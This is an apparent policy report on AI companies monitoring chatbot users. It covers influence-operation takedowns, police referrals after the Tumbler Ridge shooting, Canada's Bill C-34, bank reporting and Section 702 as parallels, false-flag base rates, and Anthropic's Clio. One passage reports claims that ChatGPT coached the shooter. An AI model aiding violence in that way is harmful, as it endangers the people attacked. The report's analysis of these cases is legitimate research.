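The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They controlled it through an invented woman, Mia Clark, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026). The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but some of it concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the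 claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. OpenAI found signs of a link to an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence network of Yevgeniy Prigozhin, the businessman behind the 2016 campaign.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the US and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, but few people seem to have noticed them.

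OpenAI had much better evidence of foreign origin than CISA's staff had when they looked at a tweet. The prompts were in Russian, there were signs that the users were in Russia, and the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports to a superior. A company that can read such reports is unlikely to mistake an American's sincere opinion for a foreign operation. But OpenAI had evidence this good only because it can read private conversations, which would be a serious power for a government to have.

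The center's published material was harder to classify. Much of it was original research by people in Latin America who, OpenAI believes, did not know they were working for Russians. Anyone who started from the articles would have found mostly sincere researchers, much as anyone tracing Russian posts in 2016 would have found mostly Americans.

OpenAI's tools for keeping foreign operators out were weak. The company does not offer its services in Russia, but the operators got in through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A ban also does not stop an operator from using another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Google has published similar findings about state-backed users of Gemini.

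OpenAI passed information about both 2026 cases to "the relevant authorities". In the United States, the FBI task force and the State Department centre that once specialised in such cases no longer exist.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or influence politics while hiding who is behind it. The definition isn't limited to foreign actors, so it would include an American campaign consultant with a set of fake personas. Unlike CISA's three categories, it requires deception about identity, so it excludes a person who is simply wrong about an election. The same monitoring also covers other subjects. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report from February, dealt with scams as well as influence operations.

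### When companies go to the police

OpenAI has changed how it describes referrals to the police. In 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 it said that it notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, which sounds more like a commitment. In 2025 the company did not refer people at risk of suicide, citing their privacy.

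The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, took place between the two statements, in February 2026. OpenAI later disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 for violent content and had considered telling the police, but had decided that the case did not meet its threshold. Its monitoring had therefore detected the problem, and any failure lay in the decision about whether to report it. Unlike CISA, whose critics thought it passed on too much, OpenAI faced lawsuits for passing on too little. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and that it is uncertain whether the law required the company to report.

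The threshold was a judgment about what might happen, and it has the same problem as a test for rare foreign rumours. Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so a lower threshold would also send the police to many more people who were never going to attack anyone.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises a company post of 30 October. The post gave no breakdown and, as Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out, no baseline. Without figures for earlier months, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has become more willing to contact the police. Even with those figures, a rise could reflect a lower threshold, more users or more threats. The total also doesn't show how many of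 the people referred were dangerous. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027.

The same post announced measures short of a referral. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. If a person's recent chats contain warning signs, it will also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. In these cases the monitoring changes the answers the person gets, and they may not know it.

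### Which duties are in force?

No measure in the table orders a company to look for influence operations. Canada's entries come from *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June.

| Duty or practice | Where | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report apparent child sexual abuse material | United States | In force |
| Follow a protocol when a user of a companion chatbot expresses suicidal thoughts | California | In force since January 2026 |
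| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life | European Union, for services that host users' content | In force, but its application to chatbots is unclear |
| Interrupt chats about suicide or serious violence and offer a human crisis service | Canada | Before Parliament |
| Disclose the criteria for police referrals and the number made | Canada | Before Parliament |
| Verify foreign cloud customers | United States | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
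| Report foreign customers' large AI training runs | United States | Proposed in 2024, legal basis revoked in 2025 |
| Refer violent threats to the police | OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Ban covert influence operations and publish reports on them | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Voluntary |

The American duty to report child abuse material is the best-established case of a company having to report its users. Companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a national clearing house that passes them to the police. OpenAI's terms disclose this reporting, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service. OpenAI also develops its own tools for finding such material and released a new one in November 2026, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

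The federal statute requires a company to report what it knows about but does not require it to search. One reason is that if the government ordered companies to search, courts could treat the searches as the government's own, and the Fourth Amendment would limit them. The lawsuits over CISA raised the same question of whether platforms' decisions should be treated as the government's. For other threats, US law lets companies volunteer information to the police in an emergency.

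The European Union makes a similar distinction. Under its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must tell the authorities if it becomes aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. A chatbot may not count as a hosting service, since it mainly generates replies.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

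Bill C-34, best known for its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, also sets rules for large chatbot services. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available.

The bill would require chatbot companies to disclose their policies and figures on police referrals, but it would not require anyone to report incidents to the police (DLA Piper, *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026). Each company would have to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, what criteria it uses for notifying police, if any, and how many referrals it made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police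 about content on their services. The companies' reports would give far more information than the single figure OpenAI has published, and more than the Senate Commerce Committee could learn about CISA's forwarding.

The guidelines could still lower the threshold for referrals. They would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, while OpenAI's test requires the risk to be imminent and credible. Companies could legally ignore the guidelines, but the regulator issuing them could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaches of the act. CISA had no such power over the platforms.

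The bill does not require companies to search their services for harmful content, although regulations could make them block child abuse images. This limit is harder to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who threatens violence unless software has recognised the threat. The model already processes every message to answer it, so a company could meet the crisis duty without keeping a record or showing the conversation to a person, but the bill does not require that design. The duties exclude private messaging on social media but not conversations with a chatbot, which many people also treat as private.

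Canada's government accepts that the bill raises constitutional questions. Its required statement on the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved. The statement explains possible justifications but is not a legal opinion that the bill is valid.

Pressure for stronger measures grew in September, after news reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety,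 Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on the Canadian blog MediaPolicy.ca, reported that by 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left, with amendments due in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass. The post predicted that the arguments would centre on the age ban and the definition of hate speech, and did not mention police referrals among the main disputes.

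*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions in the bill to later regulations. One provision, for example, would require chatbot companies to adopt any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The wording is probably broad enough for a later government to make police referrals compulsory without another vote in Parliament.

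## Could AI monitoring and customer checks widen in the same way?

In some respects they already have. But CISA's switchboarding lasted about four years, which is too short to show what happens to a monitoring duty that becomes permanent. Two American programmes have run for much longer. Banks have had reporting duties since 1970, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been in place since 2008.

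### The four dimensions applied to AI

Customer checks could widen from foreign customers to Americans. The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal covered only foreign customers, but Egan and Heim had wanted checks on American developers from the start. They also left open covering companies that train models on their own chips, and covering the computing power used to run models, which they wrote "might also be a future policy tool". A chatbot company runs its model every time someone asks it a question, so a rule on running models could reach far more businesses than a rule on training them. By Koops's definition none of this is function creep yet, because Egan and Heim published it as a proposal that anyone could dispute.

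AI companies apply their usage rules to everyone, and their monitoring software checks a Texan's chats in the same way as a Russian's. The inclusion of Americans, which caused CISA the most trouble, was therefore part of AI monitoring from the beginning. Companies could still come to know more about each person. A law that made everyone prove their identity before using a chatbot would attach a name to every flagged conversation.

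The range of subjects has grown, at least in what companies publish. OpenAI's public reports from the first half of 2024 dealt with hackers working for foreign states and with covert influence operations. By February 2025 they also covered romance scams and people using false identities to get remote jobs. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, threats of violence have featured prominently in what the company publishes about monitoring. This is limited evidence that the monitoring itself has widened, because OpenAI already banned fraud and may simply have begun to report more of what it found. Most people would also call the added subjects harmful. A shift from crimes to opinions, such as reporting users who ask for help organising a protest, would be more worrying. The referrals that OpenAI has described concern violence and child abuse, but without a breakdown outsiders cannot check whether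 there are other kinds.

Companies have also widened how they act on what they find. OpenAI began by banning users, then added police referrals, and now plans to give some users more cautious answers. Cloud providers could likewise move from recording who their customers are to refusing service, a step Heim and colleagues have already recommended.

The companies still do almost all of this work themselves. A legal duty would probably bring in contractors to check identity documents and a government office to receive reports. Judging by the banks' experience, that office would receive a great many reports.

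### Fifty years of bank reports

With the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the US government began monitoring who used banks for illicit purposes, according to Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI*. Two years later the Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in a day, and it never adjusted the figure for inflation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the Supreme Court accepted the rule in the 1970s because the sum was "abnormally large". As prices rose, the rule came to cover ordinary transactions without any official having to decide that it should.

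Financial institutions filed 20.5 million of these cash reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO found that the number had risen by about 62 percent since 2002, possibly in part because of inflation, and that law enforcement had used only a small portion of the reports.

Officials had known about the problem for decades. GAO's 1994 testimony, *Money Laundering*, estimated that 30 to 40 percent of cash reports concerned routine deposits by large businesses, and that doubling the reporting threshold would halve the number of filings. The Treasury had already exempted some businesses, but most banks were reluctant to use the exemption because the procedures confused them and they worried about liability. A bank loses little by filing a needless report but can face a penalty for failing to file a required one. AI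 companies have begun to face similar incentives, since the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits blame OpenAI for a report it did not make.

A fixed threshold for computing power could widen in reach faster than the cash threshold did. The real value of $10,000 fell by about 86 percent in the 51 years from 1972 to 2023. If the price of a given amount of computing fell by an illustrative 30 percent a year, the cost of reaching the threshold would fall by 86 percent in less than six years. A rule written for a handful of leading developers could soon cover university laboratories and small companies. The regular reviews that Egan and Heim wanted might prevent this, but the Treasury also had the power to revise its figure and left it at $10,000.

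Suspicious activity reports grew in a different way, through new laws and new subjects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Patriot Act required banks to run fuller customer identification programmes. It also let investigators ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they held accounts for named suspects. In the 2024 fiscal year institutions filed 4.7 million reports, or 12,870 a day, and OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* (2026) gives 4.8 million for the following year. The ten largest filers filed about 45 percent of the 2024 reports, according to FinCEN (2025). In 2025 banks, savings associations and credit unions filed only a little over half of all reports, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Money transfer companies and other businesses filed the rest.

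Investigators now use the reports on subjects such as fentanyl, child exploitation and human smuggling. An analysis of reports on suspected smuggling, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), found that 59 percent of those from money services businesses cited an unverifiable relationship between the sender and the recipient. A transfer company can rarely verify that the person collecting money in Guatemala is the sender's cousin, so this sign would also fit many lawful payments to relatives.

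The reports do help to catch criminals. The Business of Getting Paid's *IRS-CI Used Bank Secrecy Act Data in 94% of Cases* states that the tax authority's criminal investigators searched the reports 3.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the reports appeared in 94 percent of their cases. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because most investigations can use a few reports even if most reports help no investigation. The 94 percent figure doesn't show how many cases would have failed without the reports.

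Recent reform has mostly aimed to reduce the burden on business. FinCEN accepted four recommendations from GAO, including one to cut the number of unused cash reports. In March 2025 it stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to it. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation. FinCEN has narrowed some of the reporting, but only after more than fifty years and considerable pressure from the businesses that pay for it. People named in the reports usually don't know they are, so they can apply little pressure.

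### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court conducts a yearly review of the categories of information the agencies want and the procedures they will follow. The agencies may not target Americans, or target a foreigner in order to read a particular American's messages. But when a foreign target emails an American, the agencies receive their messages too.

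The rules on whose communications the agencies may target have not changed since 2008. The number of targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, according to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Goitein, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, is a critic of the programme, while ODNI helps to run it. In 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects. It also widened the definition of the companies that must help to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Congress voted for these expansions openly, so they were not creep.

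The closest parallel to CISA is how the agencies use what they have collected. FBI agents can search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant, and Goitein says they routinely did so before they had any factual basis to suspect a crime or a security threat. She told senators that recent violations included baseless searches for the communications of protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress. From 2018 to 2024 the law required a warrant in a small class of criminal investigations, but the FBI never complied.

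The number of searches then fell steeply.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | All searches of systems that included Section 702 data |
| 2022 | 204,090 | All searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Distinct search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Distinct search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Distinct search terms, leaving out one search tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Distinct search terms |

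The largest drop followed a change to the FBI's computer systems that required agents to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had previously been included unless they opted out. Later changes required lawyers' approval and written reasons, and the 2024 act put many of these requirements into law. The act also banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026) counts more than 50 reforms in the act.

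Goitein doubts the low figure for 2024. An FBI filter let agents pick out the people in contact with a target and read their messages, and the bureau had not counted this as searching. Nobody knows how often agents used the filter to look for Americans. ODNI calls the increase from 2024 to 2025 slight, although it was 34 percent. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center also search for Americans, and their combined number of search terms rose from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025.

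The government's record is still much better than it was before the reforms. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the FBI searches that officials reviewed. ODNI reports that the FBI received data on only about 3 percent of targets in 2025. The bureau opened no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans based on Section 702 collection from 2023 through 2025.

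The two sides disagree most about whether the government may use information for any purpose once it holds it lawfully. *Section 702*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already has, just as an agent can look at a suspect's tax return. It notes that the surveillance court has held four times that searching such information is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. Goitein replies that Congress ordered the agencies to minimise what they keep and share about Americans, an order that would mean little if every later use were allowed. Files on AI users would raise the same question.

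Congress last renewed Section 702 in 2024, for two years. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that members who wanted a warrant rule forced a ten-day extension in April 2026. After further delay the law lapsed on 12 June, but the collection continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes transition rules that keep existing court approvals in effect until they expire, and members of Congress say the court granted a one-year approval in March. Also in June, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to identify other ways of collecting the intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order.

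The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant rule, opposes renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

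### A billion users and a thousand dangerous ones

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. Software checks every user, catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, and the detector is probably better than any company could build.

- Dangerous users flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Harmless users flagged: 0.001 × 999,999,000 = 999,999

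About one in 1,000 flagged people is dangerous. As with the test for foreign rumours, catching a larger share of dangerous users would barely change this. For half of the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in a million, a thousandth of the rate assumed here.

The example also assumes one check per person. If the software instead judged each conversation separately, with the same error rate and independent errors, a harmless person who had 300 conversations in a year would have a 26 percent chance of at least one false flag. Real errors are not independent, because a crime novelist will trigger the software repeatedly while most people never do. The software would therefore wrongly flag fewer people than this suggests, but it would flag the same kinds of people repeatedly.

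Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes. If they correctly dismiss 99 percent of the false flags and keep 90 percent of the true ones, they will pass on about 10,000 harmless people and 891 dangerous ones. About one report in twelve would identify a dangerous person, which many police forces might find useful. The reviewers would also have dismissed 99 people who were planning violence, and if one of them carried out an attack, the company would come under pressure to lower its threshold.

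OpenAI actually made just over 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than 10,891, so its reviewers must be using a strict standard, or its software flags far fewer people. The police would not visit all of the million people flagged by mistake, but most of those people would still have a file, and a company has reasons to keep it. If one of them later attacks someone, investigators and lawyers will ask what the company knew. If the company kept the flags for seven years, as Anthropic can with its safety scores, and the software wrongly flagged a different million people each year, the company would hold records on seven million harmless users.

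Such a collection would be useful for purposes nobody had in mind when the software made the flags. Tax investigators search millions of bank reports, and FBI agents searched foreign intelligence for information about Americans because the data was already in their systems. Consular officers who now read visa applicants' social media posts would have an obvious reason to want a list of applicants whose chats had drawn a safety team's attention. A false flag does a person little harm while it is one of a million unread entries, but it can do much more once an official searches for that person by name and finds an entry marked "violence" without the reviewer's explanation of why the flag was wrong.

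### Where the comparison with CISA fits and where it doesn't

The comparison is weakest for customer checks, which don't have to examine what anyone writes. Egan and Heim see no privacy trade-off, because cloud companies already have the usage data for billing. They are mostly right about collection, but giving billing data to the government is a new use of it, as the FBI's searches were a new use of foreign intelligence. Still, the more likely danger is that a fixed threshold will eventually cover customers who pose no special risk.

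The misuse that worries AI researchers most is also easier to define than misinformation. Democrats and Republicans disagree about which election claims are misleading, but agree that nobody should make a nerve agent or shut down a hospital's computers. Officials also have less to gain politically from stretching the definition, since someone asking about pathogens is not criticising how they ran an election. A mandate limited to biological and cyber weapons would therefore be harder to use against people for their opinions than CISA's three categories were.

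Individual cases are still hard to judge despite that clarity. A vaccine researcher may ask the same question as a terrorist, and a company testing its own network's security needs much the same help as a criminal trying to break in. Threats of violence are even harder to judge, because people joke, write fiction and vent about politicians. A clear definition of the harm helps keep monitoring from spreading to new subjects, but it does little to keep innocent people from being flagged.

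Other differences make AI monitoring more worrying than what CISA did. CISA's staff forwarded public posts, while people tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and political doubts that they would never post. The old programme was also easier to check because the posts were public. Once the Election Integrity Partnership's tickets came out, critics could read the posts by Ron Coleman and Mollie Hemingway and judge whether they deserved reporting. Nobody could do this with private conversations without exposing the people the checking was supposed to protect.

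A few companies also hold most of the conversations with AI. CISA's arrangement depended on county officials, a non-profit, four research groups and many platforms, any of which could refuse to take part. A government that wanted chat records would need to persuade or compel only a few companies, and it has considerable power over them as their customer and regulator. In 2026 Anthropic went to court after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. An appeals court upheld the label 2–1 in September, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

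The government might obtain chats under Section 702 without any law about AI. The wider definition of service provider that Congress adopted in 2024 would probably cover a company that stores conversations with a chatbot, so agencies could seek a foreign target's chats while the existing approvals last. Collecting chats would be less likely to sweep in Americans than collecting email, since a chat usually has only one human participant. To obtain an American's own chats, agencies would need a different legal route, such as a warrant or a subpoena.

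### Could AI safety bodies become censors?

The Senate Commerce Committee ends its report on CISA by arguing that the Biden administration had begun to build a regulatory system capable of censoring what AI models take in and produce. It says CISA's history shows where this could have led.

The argument starts with 2024 guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which listed hateful content, harmful bias and large-scale misinformation campaigns among the risks that developers should manage. NIST also started a programme to test models, and the committee says that companies which had signed a voluntary White House pledge had to take part. "Red-teaming" traditionally meant attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, but the administration's definition included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The committee concludes that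 the risk list, the tests and the pledge together were the beginnings of a censorship apparatus.

The committee makes a similar case about the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. The National Science Foundation, which runs the resource, also funded misinformation research through more than 100 grants worth over $66 million between 2021 and 2023. The committee cites an award to a project at the University of California, Berkeley, as a sign of where the resource is heading.

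The committee's evidence of AI censorship is thin. It names no model output that NIST, its AI Safety Institute or the research resource suppressed, and it concludes that a censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time". NIST has no power to license or fine AI companies, and its guidance was voluntary. The committee cites the institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are weak evidence that testing was required. Testing for discriminatory answers is ordinary caution for a company whose customers may use the model to screen job applicants. The Berkeley project was studying how accurately language models measure things like income inequality and the representation of race in stories, which restricts nobody's speech.

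The committee's comparison is still somewhat persuasive. CISA's work was voluntary too, yet companies that wanted good relations with the government gave its emails prompt attention. The term "misinformation" is as vague in a federal list of AI risks as it was in CISA's three categories. A body set up to test whether models help people make weapons could start judging models' political answers by adding a line to its guidance, without a vote in Congress. The companies' replies in the committee's appendix concern only CISA, so they don't address this point.

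The committee considers only what Democrats might have done. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. That removed part of what the committee objected to, but it also showed that a president can rewrite the list of harms. The same month Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards for truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A government may choose what it buys, and the order did not cover sales to the public. But a company that sells much the same model to everyone may find it easier to change it for all users than to keep a separate version for the government.

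## What rules would hold an AI monitoring mandate to its purpose?

CISA's work widened for several reasons at once, so no single rule would have held it to its original purpose. Legislators have already tried most of the possible safeguards in other fields, which gives some evidence of how well they work. Some safeguards that suit CISA's case are a poor fit for AI monitoring. For example, a public log of officials' requests would have revealed the emails officials sent to Twitter, but it would reveal little about the monitoring of chatbots, where reports mostly go from the company to the government.

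### Limits written into the law

The simplest safeguard is a statute that states what the monitoring is for and what it excludes. A law on AI might require companies to report requests for help in making biological or chemical weapons, and add that no agency may use it to collect anything else. The exclusion matters more than the stated purpose. The law charged CISA with protecting critical infrastructure, and its officials came to read that as including public confidence in elections. If the law had excluded statements about elections, they would have had to ask Congress to change it when they decided that the threat had changed.

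The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a law separate from the agency with the same initials, roughly follows the closed-list approach. It protects companies that give the government technical data about cyberattacks, and it lists the purposes for which officials may use the data. The list includes cybersecurity but also covers threats to life, the exploitation of children, fraud and espionage, so it was broad from the start. A closed list will also omit the next danger, and Congress may take years to add it.

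A law can also define its targets by conduct rather than opinion. Conduct includes posing as an election office, running a network of invented people, and asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. CISA's three categories depended on a post's content. Under a conduct rule, CISA could have forwarded the threatening emails sent in the name of the Proud Boys, but not the posts of someone who thought mail-in voting was insecure. The drawback is that it would have had to leave alone people who spread a wrong election date in good faith, though it could still have published the correct date.

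The Privacy Act of 1974 contains an early version of this idea. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute authorises the records or they fall within authorised law enforcement. The exception is wide, and the act did not stop CISA from keeping a spreadsheet of reported posts.

### Keeping less and searching it less easily

A purpose limitation rule bars an agency from using data collected for one purpose for another. EU data protection law includes this rule and also forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires. Both rules make it harder to reuse a system simply because it already exists. They would hardly have affected CISA's forwarding of posts to the companies, since the posts were public and CISA passed them straight on. But purpose limitation would have ruled out the line in CISA's disclaimer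 that reserved the right to share the same information with law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

Deleting data protects people better than restricting its use, because a legislature can lift the restriction. The law made answers to the 1940 census confidential. In 1942 Congress suspended that protection for the war, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

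A law on AI could require companies to delete a flag within, say, 30 days after a reviewer dismissed it. But investigators might then lose the early signs of a slow plot, and the company could no longer show a wrongly accused user what its software had done. The company could keep counts of dismissed flags without names, so auditors could still calculate the error rate.

A warrant rule would require officials to get a judge's approval before searching for a citizen in data that the government or a company already held. It would not have affected CISA, which did not search private records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court set a similar rule for police, holding that they generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a phone's location history, even though the phone company already has it. Police still use these records, so the requirement seems workable in ordinary cases.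 It is harder to meet early in an investigation, when officials may have a tip but not enough evidence for a warrant.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026), proposed by Representative Andy Biggs, would have banned warrantless searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications. It would also have set an expiry date for the broader definition of service provider that Congress adopted in 2024, which probably brings chatbot companies within the programme. Congress had enacted neither change by mid-November.

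### Why US law requires reports and not searches

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrain private parties. If a courier opens a damaged parcel, finds drugs and calls the police, the courier has not violated anyone's constitutional rights. The police may look at what the courier saw, but they need a warrant to go significantly further. An AI company that reads its users' chats to enforce its own rules is in the same position as the courier.

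The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search if the government is behind it. The main case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal regulations required railways to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents, and permitted them to test the breath and urine of workers who had broken certain safety rules. The government argued that the optional tests were private action by the railways. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the regulations overrode conflicting union agreements and state laws, gave the government a right to the results, and required that workers who refused be removed from their posts for a time. The Court found that this "encouragement, endorsement, and participation" was enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply.

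The railway workers still lost because the Court held that the tests served safety, not ordinary law enforcement, and were therefore reasonable without a warrant. A compelled search can thus be legal if the government justifies it. The government failed to do so in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital hoped to use the threat of arrest to get the women into treatment, but the Court held that testing patients without their consent to produce evidence for the police was unreasonable.

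In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognised one image attached to an email as known child abuse material. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the Center, although formally a private non-profit, was a government body or at least the government's agent, because federal law gives it special duties and powers. He also found that the analyst had carried out a new search without a warrant by looking at more than AOL had. Later rulings still let prosecutors use the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

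The law on child abuse material addresses this problem. It requires companies to report only the abuse they know about, and it provides that nothing in it requires them to monitor their users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for evidence. Courts have relied on this provision when defendants argued that a company's scanning was really the government's. If Congress ordered the scanning, judges might exclude every match as the product of a warrantless search, and some offenders could go free.

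A compulsory AI monitoring law would probably face an even greater difficulty. An order to scan all conversations for signs of violence and report them to the police looks more like *Ferguson* than *Skinner*, because its immediate purpose is to give the police evidence about individuals. Congress would have a better chance in court if it required companies to interrupt dangerous conversations or refuse dangerous requests, without requiring them to tell anyone. It could also copy the child abuse statute and require companies to report only what they happen to find. That protects prosecutions, but a company could avoid having to report by not looking.

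Official pressure short of an order, such as guidelines from a regulator that can issue fines, might also turn a company's scans into government searches. The railway tests in *Skinner* counted as government searches even though they were optional.

The doctrine gives most users little protection. Courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment covers chats with an AI model as it generally covers email, especially when a company's terms warn that it reviews them. Even if it does, the usual remedy is to exclude evidence from a criminal trial, which does not help someone who is wrongly flagged by software and never charged.

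Customer checks raise fewer problems, because they concern identities and bills, not what people write. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the requirement that banks report cash transactions. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The city could still require hotels to keep the registers. A rule that let officials inspect a cloud company's customer files at will would be open to the same challenge.

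### Monitoring that sees less

Some of the conflict disappears if nobody needs to read individual conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a multi-stage system for studying how people use its models.

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and notes general features, such as the topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
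4. The system drops groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

Analysts using Anthropic's Clio can see that many people asked for help with, say, job applications, but not who they were. Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and it recovered the right topics about 94 percent of the time. Clio also helped expose a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had looked suspicious, and the network was visible only in the pattern across accounts.

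This method suits influence operations, which usually involve many accounts doing similar things. It would also have suited much of CISA's work, since an official who wanted to correct a rumour about marker pens needed to know that it was spreading, not who had posted it. But Clio is nearly useless against one person planning an attack, because the system drops groups of one. Someone also has to trace a suspicious group back to its accounts before the company can ban them, which removes the privacy protection for those users. And a model still reads every conversation in the sample, so privacy depends on the company following its own design.

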